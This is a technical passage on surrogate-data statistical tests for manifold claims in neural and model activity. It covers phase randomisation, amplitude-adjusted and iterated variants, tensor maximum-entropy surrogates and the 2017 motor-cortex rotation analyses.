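Phase randomisation can't test whether the means of a perfectly stationary ring lie on a circle, because the surrogates have exactly the same shape as the data. It can test for an empty centre in a long recording if the activity moves around the ring irregularly. If the activity circles at constant speed and completes a whole number of turns, it contains a single frequency, and changing the phase only changes the starting point.

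Tensor maximum-entropy surrogates and draws from a fitted Gaussian process match the chosen statistics only on average, so most test statistics vary from one surrogate to the next. This variation may be too small to be useful, because with many independent units every surrogate's Gram matrix is close to the average. For a table of months by units, the tensor method sets that average equal to the data's own Gram matrix, including the ring. A Gaussian process has the same problem if the researcher fits all 78 distinct entries of a 12 by 12 kernel. A kernel with only a few parameters lets the surrogates differ from the data in ways the test can detect.

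The table compares the five nulls. "Shuffle" means permuting whole rows, and phase randomisation uses the same phases for all units.

| Null | Preserves | Match | Destroys | Claims it can test | Statistics it leaves constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | The set of activity vectors, and so the unit covariance | Exact | Order and smoothness along the index | That activity is related to the index at all | Every statistic that ignores the labels, including variance explained, roundness and an empty centre |
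| Random orthogonal mixing of rows | Column means and unit covariance | Exact | Smoothness and non-Gaussian shape | An empty centre or other non-Gaussian shape in independent activations | Variance explained by each component; participation ratio |
| Phase randomisation | Unit covariance and all circular correlations within and between units | Exact | Timing of events along the index; most non-Gaussian shape | Structure beyond a stationary, linear Gaussian process | Variance explained by each component; all distances if the Gram matrix is circulant |
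| Tensor maximum entropy | Means and covariances along each axis of the data array | In expectation | Higher-order structure, and links between axes that the covariances do not imply | Structure that links the axes, such as one rule of change shared by all conditions | None of the shape statistics exactly; distances hardly vary if there are many independent units |
| Gaussian process with a fitted kernel | The fitted mean and smoothness, plus unit covariance if the model includes it | In expectation | Departures from the kernel, and non-Gaussian shape | Closure, kinks or uneven spacing that the kernel does not contain | None of the shape statistics exactly; distances stay close to those the kernel implies if there are many independent units |

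Shuffling applies a permutation matrix P, which is orthogonal and reassigns the month labels without moving the points. The ring statistic from the first section measures roundness without using the labels, so it has the same value for the real months and for every shuffle of them. Shuffling can change only statistics that use the calendar order.

Researchers can define a null hypothesis by a class of processes or by a list of preserved properties. Schreiber and Schmitz note that these definitions agree for a stationary, linear Gaussian process, because its power spectrum determines all its other properties. Rejecting the null is then evidence against the whole class. For most other lists of properties, nobody knows the corresponding class of processes, so a researcher can only ask whether the listed properties account for the test statistic. In *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building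 precise neural controls*, Savin and Tkačik describe maximum entropy as a general method for building surrogates that preserve a chosen set of statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. The researcher must still choose the statistics.

### Whether the covariance or the manifold comes first

All these tests treat covariance and smoothness as simple facts that might account for an apparent manifold. One objection is that the manifold may instead cause both. Suppose a brain circuit confines its activity to a ring, and the position on the ring follows the direction an animal is facing. Neurons that prefer similar directions will be active together, which produces the covariance between units. The animal turns gradually, which makes the activity smooth. Surrogates that match both features therefore preserve two effects of the ring, so a test against them may fail to detect the ring even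 though it exists.

Elsayed and Cunningham acknowledge this dependence in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They call the simpler features primary. They assume that these features are known in advance and do not result from the population structure, and they describe this assumption as subjective. They note that some researchers treat the population structure as primary instead. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, Li's 2018 commentary on their paper, lists the primary features as the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation of signals across neurons.

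Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) found a reason to take the objection seriously in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*. They studied arrays of activity with axes for neurons, conditions and time, and asked along which axis the data have the simplest structure. If each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few external variables, such as the position and speed of a hand, a few patterns describe all the neurons. If the activity instead evolves by a fixed linear rule from a different starting state in each condition, a few patterns describe all the conditions, because each condition's time course is a weighted sum of the time courses that start from a few basic states.

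In one comparison of existing motor cortex models, only those in which the population drives its own activity matched recordings from primary motor cortex. The covariance along each axis of the data reflects how many patterns that axis needs, so it may carry evidence about the mechanism. Surrogates that preserve these covariances would share some of that evidence with the data, so failing to reject the null hypothesis would be poor grounds for dismissing a dynamical mechanism.

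Elsayed and Cunningham's reply is sound, but it makes the conclusion conditional. If the test doesn't reject, the researcher has no evidence that the manifold adds anything to the preserved covariances, though a manifold may still have produced them.

For condition means, the Gram matrix and the shape contain the same information, so neither is a simpler fact that explains the other, and analysing the same data further can't settle which came first. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show how to recover the Gram matrix from the distances. If D holds the squared distances and H is the matrix that subtracts the mean, the centred Gram matrix is −½HDH.

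A cloud of individual activations is different, because points spread evenly around a circle determine the covariance, but many other shapes have the same covariance. If the cloud has an empty centre that suitable Gaussian surrogates lack, covariance alone can't explain its shape, whether a researcher regards the circle or the covariance as primary.

Evidence from outside the activations can help where the shape and the covariance are equivalent. The co-occurrence statistics that Karkada and colleagues took from text are a possible source of the months' Gram matrix, and using them doesn't require assuming a ring inside the model. For a brain circuit, an experimenter could remove the external variable and check whether the activity still stays on the ring. If it does, smooth changes in that variable can't be what keeps it there.

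## Phase-randomised surrogates for ordered activity

Phase randomisation preserves how strongly activity varies at each frequency but randomises where the peaks and troughs fall. It applies to activity measured at evenly spaced points in a sequence, such as a neural population's firing rates every ten milliseconds or a language model's activity at successive words.

### One unit

Suppose one unit has activity x(r) at positions r = 0 to K − 1, with a mean of zero. The Fourier transform splits this series into waves. With ω = exp(2πi/K) as before, where i is √−1, the wave with k cycles has the coefficient

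a(k) = (1/√K) Σᵣ x(r) ω^(−kr).

This is a complex number. Its length |a(k)| is the amplitude of the wave, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the peaks fall. The method of Theiler and colleagues has four steps:

1. Compute the coefficients and keep their amplitudes.
2. For each k between zero and K/2, draw a new phase α(k) at random between 0 and 2π.
3. Give the coefficient for −k the opposite phase, −α(k).
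4. Invert the transform to get a new series.

The opposite phases in step 3 make the imaginary parts cancel, so the surrogate is real-valued. This conjugate symmetry is easy to get wrong. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* (Theiler, Linsay and Rubin, 1993) corrects a faulty recipe for it from earlier work. If K is even, the wave with K/2 cycles has no free phase and can only keep or flip its sign.

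The surrogate has the same autocovariance as the data because of the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, which says that the autocovariance is the Fourier transform of the squared amplitudes. Shifting a series by m positions multiplies each coefficient a(k) by ω^(km). When we multiply the series by its shifted copy and add up the products, each phase meets its own negative and cancels:

(1/K) Σᵣ x(r) x(r + m) = (1/K) Σₖ |a(k)|² cos(2πkm/K).

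The right-hand side contains only amplitudes, so changing the phases does not affect it. The sum on the left wraps around, pairing the last positions with the first, so this is the circular autocovariance. The surrogates match the more usual estimates only approximately, because those estimates leave out the pairs that wrap around. The difference is small for lags much shorter than the recording.

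The null hypothesis is that the series comes from a stationary, linear Gaussian process, in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of earlier values plus Gaussian noise. A researcher could also produce surrogates by fitting such a model and running it, but Theiler and colleagues preferred the Fourier method, partly because it is numerically more stable. If the data are nearly periodic, a small error in the fitted weights can make the simulated series grow without limit.

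### Many units at once

For a population, Prichard and Theiler multiply the coefficient aⱼ(k) of each unit j by exp(iα(k)), using the same α(k) for every unit. The cross-spectrum of units j and l multiplies one coefficient by the complex conjugate of the other, so α(k) cancels.

The new phases must be shared across units and added to the original ones. For example, two units that follow cos(2πr/K) and sin(2πr/K) together trace a circle. Adding the same phase to both only moves the starting point around the circle. Replacing both phases with the same new value makes the two units identical, so the circle collapses to a line.

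Adding an independent phase to each unit turns the circle into an ellipse. If the phases are α and β, the correlation between the units changes from zero to sin(β − α). The first principal component then holds 82% of the variance on average, compared with 50% in the data. The real circle would be rounder than almost every surrogate, but only because the surrogates have lost the quarter-cycle delay between the two units.

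Randomising each unit's phases independently removes the correlations between units, which is a bigger problem in larger populations. If 100 units are all mixtures of two irregular signals, their activity lies in a plane. With independent phases, each unit gets its own time course, and the surrogates spread over as many dimensions as the number of units and the length of the recording allow. A test against these surrogates would confirm that the activity is low-dimensional whenever the units are correlated.

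A test can still detect a lot when the surrogates use shared phases. Paluš (1995), in *Detecting nonlinearity in multivariate time series*, tried them on 16,384 samples of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution moves chaotically around a two-lobed surface. The third variable has almost no linear correlation with the other two, though it depends on them strongly. Paluš measured how much information the variables share, using both a general measure and a version that responds only to linear correlation. The linear measure agreed between data and surrogates, but the general measure was higher in the data by hundreds of standard deviations. The agreement on the linear measure rules out badly matched surrogates as the cause of this difference.

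### Bursts and distorted measurements

The bursting series of Schreiber and Schmitz, from the first section, shows how a test using plain phase randomisation can reject the null hypothesis for an uninteresting reason. The series is the cube of a linear Gaussian process x. Relative to the standard deviation, cubing shrinks small fluctuations and enlarges large ones. A value of x one standard deviation from the mean ends up only 0.26 standard deviations from the mean of the cubed series, while a value at three ends up at seven. The average fourth power divided by the squared variance rises from 3 to 46.

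A phase-randomised surrogate of this series is a sum of many waves with random phases, so its values are close to Gaussian and it has few bursts. The test would therefore reject the hypothesis that the series comes from a linear Gaussian process. The rejection is correct, but the only nonlinearity is in the measurement, and the series develops over time in an ordinary way.

The amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT) is a version of phase randomisation that allows for a monotonic distortion of a Gaussian signal. It first draws one Gaussian number for each data point and arranges these numbers in the same rank order as the data, so that the largest number falls where the data are largest. This approximately undoes the distortion. It then randomises the phases of the Gaussian series and arranges the original data values in the rank order of the result. The surrogate contains exactly the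 same values as the data, so its bursts can be as large.

The null hypothesis is now that the data come from a linear Gaussian process whose values have been transformed by a fixed function that preserves their order. Cubing qualifies, but squaring does not, because it gives x and −x the same value. Schreiber and Schmitz give sunspot numbers as an example of data that break this condition, since they are roughly proportional to the square of a magnetic field. Rectification, which many models of neurons and artificial networks use, also breaks it, because it sets all negative values to zero and so loses their order.

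Filtering after the distortion also violates the null hypothesis. Schreiber and Schmitz took a linear series x, replaced it with exp(x/2), and subtracted from each value the one five steps earlier. The exponential series satisfies the null hypothesis, but the differences rose slowly and fell quickly, and the test rejected the null hypothesis for them at the 99% level. Neuroscientists who smooth or difference firing rates before testing them could get a rejection for the same reason.

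AAFT surrogates also have a flatness bias, meaning that their power is spread too evenly across frequencies. With a finite sample, the Gaussian numbers undo the distortion imperfectly, and the errors at different positions are nearly independent, so they add white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. Schreiber and Schmitz found a clear discrepancy even with 4,096 samples of breathing from a patient with sleep apnoea. The bias is worst for short, strongly correlated series, which are also the most likely to form smooth curves. In a test of a manifold claim, the bias makes the surrogates too jagged, so the real curve looks unusually smooth by comparison.

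The iterated version reduces this bias. *On the discrimination power of measures for nonlinearity in a time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 1997) describes an algorithm that alternates between two corrections. The first replaces the surrogate's Fourier amplitudes with those of the data while keeping its current phases. The second rearranges the data values to follow the rank order of the result. Each correction slightly disturbs what the other has fixed, but the changes shrink until the order stops changing. The researcher can stop after either correction, so the final surrogate matches either the data's values or its amplitudes exactly, and the other approximately.

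When there are several units, the amplitude step also has to restore the phase differences between them. At each frequency, Schreiber and Schmitz add the same shift to every unit's original phase, choosing the shift that brings the phases as close as possible to their current values. They applied this to 1,944 simultaneous measurements of heart rate and breathing in a sleeping person. Unlike surrogates made separately for each signal, these surrogates approximately preserved the correlation between the two signals at each lag.

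Rank ordering works on each unit separately, so it preserves the unit covariance only approximately and can add dimensions absent from the data. It is worth using when the distribution of each unit's activity could explain the result. If most units are silent most of the time, surrogates without rank ordering will differ from the data in nearly every statistic sensitive to non-Gaussian values, whether or not there is a manifold.

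### Structure left in iterated surrogates

Iterated surrogates start with random phases, but nothing keeps them random in later steps. Räth and Monetti (2008) checked this in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* by plotting the phase at each frequency against the phase at the next. Independent phases fill such a plot evenly. Räth and Monetti inserted two spikes into a linear series, made an iterated surrogate of it, and found strong patterns in the plot. Some of the pattern remained after they removed the spikes from the surrogate, so the iteration itself had produced that part.

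They then tested a chaotic series, one variable of the Lorenz system, by measuring how well each value could be predicted from similar moments in the past. They compared the standard methods with a new one that imposes random phases at every iteration and lets the amplitudes drift slightly instead. The average prediction error of the new surrogates differed from that of the data by 70%. The difference was smaller for the standard surrogates, at 51% for AAFT and 33% for iterated AAFT, because they were more predictable than a linear series should be.

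All three methods still detected the chaos, at five to seven standard deviations. In a further comparison, Räth and Monetti also let the power at each frequency vary from one surrogate to the next. The new method still gave 5.9 standard deviations, but the iterated method gave only 2.1, which they did not count as significant.

*Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) and *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series* (2016) followed *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* in describing cases where leftover phase correlations hid real nonlinearity. The 2016 paper also confirms that plain phase randomisation, which stops after one inversion, does not have this problem. The main risk from phase correlations is therefore a loss of statistical power. A researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis with iterated surrogates could map the data to Gaussian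 values and repeat the test with plain surrogates.

### Why a steady ring matches its own surrogates

The main limitation for manifold claims, even with perfect surrogates, is that a perfectly stationary ring has the same shape as every one of its surrogates, as described in the previous section. The activity of all d units is a sum of ellipses, one for each frequency, and the wave with k cycles goes around its ellipse k times. The shapes match because shared phase randomisation preserves the size, orientation and direction of travel of every ellipse and changes only the point on each where the activity starts.

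For a perfectly stationary ring, whose Gram matrix is circulant, each ellipse is a circle and the circles lie in perpendicular planes. If K is even, the fastest wave alternates between two points instead of tracing a circle. Changing the starting points rotates each plane by its own angle, which does not change the distance between any two points on the ring.

The test can therefore never properly reject the null hypothesis, although rounding errors may make the real value rank first or last if the software does not treat such small differences as ties.

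Actual condition means rarely have an exactly circulant Gram matrix, so their surrogates will differ a little. This doesn't solve the problem, because the test can then detect only unevenness in the ring, such as a wide gap between two of the months. That unevenness shrinks as the means approach a perfect ring.

The direction of travel causes a similar difficulty. A researcher who claims that activity rotates consistently in one direction might measure the average area it sweeps out around the centre at each step. This average is a sum of products of activity values one step apart, so the cross-spectrum determines it. The surrogates therefore have the same average area as the data, apart from the contribution of the step that joins the end to the beginning.

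### Irregular movement around a ring

Phase-randomised surrogates can still give a useful test for an empty centre when the recording is long and the movement around the ring is irregular. The real activity stays on the circle. Irregular movement contains many frequencies, and when their phases are randomised, the waves sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel, so the surrogates pass through the middle and fill the disc.

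The fourth-power ratio from the previous section, which is 1 for a circle and 2 for a Gaussian cloud, shows how many frequencies this takes. Write the position in the plane as a complex number, z(r) = Σₖ cₖ ω^(kr), and suppose that the activity always goes around in the same direction, so that only positive k matter. Expanding |z|⁴ gives products of four coefficients. Averaging over the random phases removes every product except those in which the phases cancel in pairs, leaving

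2(Σ|cₖ|²)² − Σ|cₖ|⁴.

Dividing by (Σ|cₖ|²)² gives an average ratio of 2 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the variance at frequency k. A single frequency gives 1, the value for a circle. Two equally strong frequencies give 1.5, and twenty give 1.95. The surrogates therefore fill the disc only if the variance is spread over many frequencies, which requires a recording much longer than the time over which the movement stays predictable.

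If the activity moves at constant speed, the result depends on when the recording stops. If it stops after exactly ten turns, every surrogate is a circle. If it stops after ten and a half, the waves with ten and eleven cycles each account for about 41% of the variance, and their neighbours account for the rest. The average ratio for the surrogates then rises to about 1.67, while the ratio for the real activity stays at about 1. The test now rejects the null hypothesis, although the ring is unchanged.

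Phase-randomised surrogates can falsely suggest nonlinear structure in a strongly periodic series, as Theiler and colleagues found in 1993 with the brightness of a variable white dwarf star, which oscillated about once every 50 samples. After they smoothed the data, an estimate of fractal dimension differed from the surrogates by about four standard deviations. However, the difference never exceeded 8%, and a purely linear statistic also separated the data from the surrogates. They then tested a sine wave with added noise, which they knew had no nonlinear structure, and got the same result. With 2,048 points, the amplitude of the sine wave's surrogates rose and fell as neighbouring frequencies moved in and out of phase. Cutting the series to 2,014 points, close to a whole number of oscillations, largely removed this effect. They therefore dismissed the evidence for nonlinear structure in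 the star's brightness.

The closest published example of a hole that appears in real data but not in suitable surrogates comes from an epileptic seizure. Schreiber and Schmitz took 1,875 samples of the electric field inside a patient's brain and plotted each value against the one five samples earlier. The plot had a hole in the middle. An iterated surrogate with the same values and nearly the same spectrum also oscillated, but the size of its oscillations varied differently, and its plot had no such hole.

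Schreiber and Schmitz's formal test measured how well past values predicted future ones, rather than the hole. The prediction error was smaller in the data than in any of the 99 surrogates, which rejects the null hypothesis at the 99% level. But the error was still more than half the signal's standard deviation, so they thought low-dimensional chaos unlikely. Other researchers had suggested a noisy limit cycle, a loop that activity keeps returning to despite disturbances. The result is compatible with this but does not establish it, and Schreiber and Schmitz could offer the clinicians only limited insight into the cause of the oscillations.

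### Ends that do not meet

Phase randomisation treats a recording as if its end joined its start, so any difference between the two ends acts as a jump, which has power at all frequencies. In the data, the phases of these frequencies line up so that the jump falls at the join. Random phases spread it over the whole surrogate as small, fast fluctuations. Schreiber and Schmitz show this with 1,500 values of a slowly varying linear process. The surrogates were visibly crinkled, so a test could easily reject the null hypothesis even though the hypothesis is true.

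They measure the mismatch as the squared difference between the first and last values, divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. In their example the mismatch was only 0.45%, but it dominated the high frequencies. A second measure compares the slopes at the two ends. The simplest remedy is to search for a shorter stretch of the recording whose ends match. A stretch of 1,350 values reduced the mismatch to 0.00001% and removed the crinkles. When a recording has several units, their software averages the mismatch across them.

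This remedy fails for arches. The first principal component of a long random walk follows half a cosine wave, from one extreme to the other. Its ends differ by twice the amplitude, so the mismatch for K steps is 4/(K/2), or 8/K. For 1,000 steps this is 0.8%, almost twice the value that spoiled the example above. Because the component never reverses direction, no shorter stretch has matching ends. Cutting the record also increases the mismatch, which approaches 12/L for a short, nearly straight stretch of L steps. The surrogates are closed loops with added jitter, so almost any smooth drift will look unusual by comparison. To test an arch, a researcher needs surrogates whose ends are also free to differ, such as draws from a Gaussian process.

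Windowing, which fades the series to zero at both ends, removes the jump but adds a slow wave. Schreiber and Schmitz also describe a more accurate method based on simulated annealing. It starts with a random shuffle and keeps swapping pairs of values until the autocovariance, computed without wrapping the end of the series around to the start, matches that of the data. As it runs, it accepts fewer and fewer swaps that worsen the match. Generating one surrogate of the 1,500 values took six hours on a 1990s desktop computer.

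A researcher could swap whole population activity vectors, but like any shuffle of rows, this leaves the points unchanged, so it can only test claims about their order.

### Drift, single events and irregular spacing

The surrogates are stationary even if the data are not, a problem that *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls the "nonstationarity trap". A rejection may therefore mean only that the average or variability of the activity changed during the recording. *Detecting frequency modulation in stochastic time series data* (2021) makes use of this by testing with AAFT surrogates whether a signal's frequency changed over time, after checks for nonlinearity had found none. A researcher testing for a manifold has to rule out such changes instead.

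A single event is enough to make the test reject the null hypothesis. Schreiber and Schmitz gave a linear process one large kick in a series of 5,000 values. The surrogates had many smaller spikes scattered along the series instead of one large spike, and the test found significant nonlinearity at the 99% level. A stimulus that appears once during each recording could have the same effect on neural activity.

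One remedy is to add the drift to the null hypothesis. Schreiber and Schmitz did this for 1,500 daily returns on a German bond future, whose variability changed over the years. They used annealing to make surrogates that matched the data's autocovariance at lags up to five days and its average and variance within a moving window of 100 days. The data were then no more asymmetric in time than the surrogates.

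A faster option is the truncated Fourier transform, which randomises only the phases above a chosen frequency and leaves the slower waves unchanged. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) explains that this preserves the local mean and variance, and adds an amplitude-adjusted version that also preserves the distribution of values. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) warns that setting the cut-off too high leaves the surrogates almost identical to the data. Even a low cut-off can cause this problem when testing manifold claims. A ring or arch that the activity traces once consists mostly of the slowest waves, so truncated surrogates would preserve it along with the drift.

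Short series have few phases to randomise. A surrogate for the twelve months has five random phases and one random sign, and one for the seven days of the week has only three random phases. One combination of these phases only moves the starting point along the same curve. Generating thousands of surrogates gives a precise P-value but does not widen the range of possible shapes. Rank ordering adds further errors, since twelve values give a poor estimate of any distortion.

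Unevenly spaced index values are a problem because the standard Fourier transform assumes equal steps. Interpolating the activity onto an even grid adds smooth structure that a researcher can't distinguish from structure in the original data. Schreiber and Schmitz instead estimate the autocovariance from all pairs of values whose separation falls within a given bin, and use annealing to make the surrogates match it.

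They tried this on 538 measurements of oxygen isotopes in a Greenland ice core, a record of temperatures from 10,000 to 2,000 years ago. The samples were unevenly spaced in time because snowfall and the density of the ice varied. With bins of five years and separations of up to 1,000 years, they found no difference between the data and 19 surrogates. Narrow bins may hold so few pairs that only a handful of orderings match, while wide bins can miss important correlations. Both problems are worse for a dozen condition means at irregular values, such as a list of historical years, because there are only 66 pairs to divide among the bins.

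## Tensor maximum-entropy surrogates

Phase randomisation treats a recording as a single ordered series. Many experiments record activity over the same time window under several conditions, such as reaches to different targets, so the data form a three-way array of times, units and conditions. Tensor maximum-entropy (TME) surrogates match the data's covariance along each axis of this array and are otherwise as random as possible. Elsayed and Cunningham introduced them in *Structure in neural population recordings* and used them to test two earlier claims about the prefrontal and motor cortex.

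### One array, three covariances

Let x(t, n, c) be the activity of unit n at time t in condition c, after subtracting the means. Each axis has its own covariance matrix, the marginal covariance, which adds up products of activity over the other two axes. For time it is

S(t, t′) = Σₙ Σ꜀ x(t, n, c) x(t′, n, c),

and the matrices for units and conditions follow the same pattern. The time covariance measures smoothness, the unit covariance is the one defined earlier, and the condition covariance shows which conditions evoke similar activity. If the array has only one time point, the condition covariance is the Gram matrix of the condition means.

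Each covariance matrix sums over the other axes, so none of them shows how the axes are linked. Suppose unit 1 peaks 50 milliseconds before unit 2 in every condition. The time covariance pools the two units, and the unit covariance relates them only at the same moment, so neither shows which unit peaks first. Shared-phase surrogates keep the order because they preserve the cross-spectrum, which does show it. TME surrogates can therefore test some claims about order and direction that shared-phase surrogates can't.

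### The maximum-entropy problem

The entropy of a probability distribution p, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, measures how spread out p is. TME uses the distribution with the highest entropy among those whose expected marginal covariances equal those of the data.

Lagrange multipliers give a solution in which each constrained quantity appears in the exponent of p with its own multiplier. Each quantity is a sum of products of two activity values, so the exponent is quadratic and p is Gaussian. The multipliers for each axis form a matrix with the same eigenvectors as that axis's covariance.

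It helps to rewrite the array in terms of these eigenvectors. The entry z(i, j, k) is then the amount of activity that combines time pattern i, unit pattern j and condition pattern k. In this joint eigenbasis the density is proportional to

exp(−Σ (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ) z(i, j, k)²),

where a, b and c are the multipliers for the three axes. The entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance

v(i, j, k) = 1 / (2(aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ)).

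The multipliers can be found from the known eigenvalues of the three covariance matrices. For each time pattern i, the variances v(i, j, k) summed over all j and k must equal that pattern's eigenvalue, and the same holds for every unit and condition pattern. A numerical optimiser can solve these equations. If the researcher drops the constraints on units and conditions, the corresponding multipliers are zero, and each time eigenvalue is shared equally among all combinations of unit and condition.

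This structure makes large arrays manageable. An array of 61 times, 218 neurons and 108 conditions has about 1.4 million entries, and a covariance matrix for all pairs of entries would contain about a trillion distinct numbers. TME needs only 61 + 218 + 108 = 387 multipliers. Each eigenvector of the full covariance matrix is the Kronecker product of a time eigenvector, a neuron eigenvector and a condition eigenvector, so each of its entries is the product of one entry from each of the three. To make a surrogate, the researcher draws an independent Gaussian number for each array entry, scales it to the right variance, rotates the array along one axis at a time with three small matrices, and adds the means back.

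### Two axes by hand

An array with two time points and two units can be solved by hand. Suppose both covariance matrices have eigenvalues 3 and 1. The axes are then interchangeable, so a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂, and the variances are v₁₁ = 1/(4a₁), v₂₂ = 1/(4a₂) and v₁₂ = v₂₁ = 1/(2(a₁ + a₂)).

Write x for v₁₂. The eigenvalues require v₁₁ + x = 3 and x + v₂₂ = 1. The formulas for the variances also imply that 1/v₁₁ + 1/v₂₂ = 2/v₁₂, so

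1/(3 − x) + 1/(1 − x) = 2/x.

This simplifies to 2x² − 6x + 3 = 0. The root between 0 and 1 is x = (3 − √3)/2 = 0.63, which gives a₁ = 0.106 and a₂ = 0.683.

The table compares this solution with the data and with a product-form Gaussian, in which each variance is the product of the two eigenvalues divided by the total variance of 4.

| Time pattern, unit pattern | Squared entry in the data | TME variance | Product-form variance |
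|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

All three columns satisfy the constraints. For TME, 2.37 + 0.63 = 3 and 0.63 + 0.37 = 1. For the product form, 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The entropy of independent Gaussians rises with the logarithm of the product of their variances. That product is 0.348 for TME and 0.316 for the product form, so TME's entropy is higher by ½ ln(0.348/0.316) = 0.048 nats.

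The data column contains two zeros because the singular value decomposition of any two-way table pairs each time pattern with one unit pattern. The covariances do not contain this pairing, so the surrogates spread the variance over all four combinations.

TME differs only slightly from the product form in entropy, but the difference affects smoothness. In the product form, the first time pattern has three times the variance of the second in every unit pattern. In TME, the ratio is 3.7 for the stronger unit pattern and 1.7 for the weaker one. If the first time pattern varies slowly, the leading component of a TME surrogate is smoother than the array as a whole. Researchers usually plot leading components, so a product-form null would make the real curve look more unusual than it is.

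The surrogates also depend on which units the researcher recorded. Suppose each of the two units follows one unit pattern. If the researcher records only the first unit, all its variance is in the first time pattern, and surrogates fitted to it keep the variance there. Surrogates fitted to both units put 21% of the first unit's variance (0.63 out of 3) in the second time pattern. Porta Mana, Rostami and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum-entropy and representative samples of neuronal activity*, prove a similar result for neurons scored as active or inactive. Applying maximum entropy to the recorded neurons gives a different distribution from applying it to the larger population and then restricting the result to the recorded neurons. They favour starting with the larger population, because researchers usually want to generalise to neurons they did not record.

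### Corrected Fisher randomisation

TME matches the covariances only on average, and its surrogates are Gaussian, so they can contain negative firing rates. Elsayed and Cunningham also proposed corrected Fisher randomisation (CFR), which shuffles the conditions of the real responses separately for each unit, breaking the relationships between units. It then replaces each unit with a weighted sum of the shuffled units, using weights that approximately restore the original means and covariances. Each surrogate's covariances are close to the data's, and because the surrogate mixes real responses, it can keep some of their non-Gaussian features.

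CFR surrogates, however, are less random. *Multicanonical MCMC for Sampling Rare Events* (2013) raises this problem for all surrogates made by optimisation, including Schreiber's, which used simulated annealing. A surrogate test needs unbiased draws from the null distribution. An optimiser finds arrays that satisfy the constraints, but it may reach some of them far more often than others. For example, an algorithm that shuffles the data and stops once the covariances are close enough will favour arrays near its starting points.

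TME does not have this bias, because each surrogate is an independent draw from a known distribution. If both methods give the same result, a researcher can be more confident that neither loose matching nor biased sampling explains it.

### The tests of 2017

Elsayed and Cunningham's first test used recordings of 571 and 217 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged stimuli and reported decisions. Earlier work had found readouts, or weighted sums of the neurons' activity, that followed either the stimulus or the decision. Elsayed and Cunningham checked whether such readouts would be expected from the covariances alone, as in their two-neuron example.

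The decision readout exceeded the full null, which preserves all three covariances, but the stimulus readout did not, with P-values from 0.28 to 0.72. The prefrontal cortex may still carry information about the stimulus. If similar stimuli evoke similar activity, the condition covariance includes that similarity, so the surrogates contain much of the same tuning.

The second test concerned a 2012 finding by Mark Churchland and colleagues that activity in a monkey's motor and premotor cortex rotates in the same direction during many different reaches. One of their datasets has 218 neurons and 108 conditions, where each condition is a straight or curved reach. Elsayed and Cunningham measured how well a single linear rule, ẋ = Mx, predicts the rate of change of the population's activity from its current state in every condition.

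They compared the fit with three types of surrogate. Time-only surrogates are as smooth as the data, but their units and conditions vary independently. A better fit in the data than in these surrogates could therefore reflect only correlations between neurons. Time-unit surrogates also preserve these correlations, so their activity occupies about as many dimensions as the data. Full surrogates preserve the similarity between conditions too. The fit was better for the real data than for any of the three types (P < 0.001).

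A small example shows why the condition covariance matters. Suppose two units follow cos(ωt + φ) and sin(ωt + φ), where the phase φ differs between conditions and is spread evenly around the circle. The activity moves anticlockwise in every condition, so a rule that allows only rotation fits perfectly (R² = 1).

Each axis of this array has two equal eigenvalues, so TME gives all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries the same variance. Any surrogate is then a sum of anticlockwise and clockwise circles. If their total variances are P and Q, the best rotation has

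R² = ((P − Q)/(P + Q))².

P and Q follow the same distribution, so the two directions partly cancel. With K equally strong condition patterns, R² averages 1/(2K + 1). Here K = 2, because the conditions vary only through the cosine and sine of their phase. R² therefore averages 0.2, and only about 0.4% of surrogates have an R² above 0.9.

If the surrogates did not preserve the condition covariance, their variance would spread over every possible condition pattern. With 108 conditions, the average R² would be 1/217, or about 0.005. Even a weak tendency to rotate would produce a noticeably higher R². The full null is harder to reject because it accounts for the similarity among many of the reaches.

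### What the rotations in motor cortex mean

The full null doesn't preserve a shared direction of rotation, so any process that produces one can pass the test, and a pass doesn't identify which process it was. Churchland and colleagues interpreted the rotations as evidence that motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which preparatory activity sets a starting state and the population then generates the pattern for the muscles. The older, representational view is that individual neurons encode features of the movement, such as its speed and direction.

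Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) had shown in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, before Elsayed and Cunningham's test, that activity from a representational model can also rotate. They simulated 200 neurons tuned to the velocity of reaches in 13 directions. Each neuron had its own delay between its activity and the movement, as real neurons do. They applied jPCA, the method Churchland and colleagues had used. It reduces the activity to six principal components and fits a linear rule whose matrix is skew-symmetric (M = −Mᵀ), which allows only rotation.

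Rotation described the simulated neurons' activity about as well as it described real neurons' activity. Michaels and colleagues divided the R² of the rotation-only rule by that of an unrestricted linear rule and got 0.79 for the model and 0.77 for motor cortex. Rotation increased rapidly once the delays varied by more than the length of each neuron's burst of activity. The model had no internal dynamics, so we can't use the plot or this ratio to distinguish between the two views.

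To separate them, Michaels and colleagues developed a covariance-matched permutation test. Like CFR, it begins by shuffling the conditions independently for each neuron. It then swaps pairs of conditions within a neuron, keeping only the swaps that bring the covariance between neurons closer to the original, until the similarity exceeds 95%. The surrogate data retain all the real values and each neuron's delay.

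The tuning model did not rotate significantly more than its surrogates (P = 0.71), and neither did a more detailed model whose neurons also responded to position, acceleration and sometimes jerk (P = 0.09). A simulated dynamical system and the motor cortex recordings both rotated much more than their surrogates (P < 0.001 for both), with a difference of 4.1 standard deviations for motor cortex.

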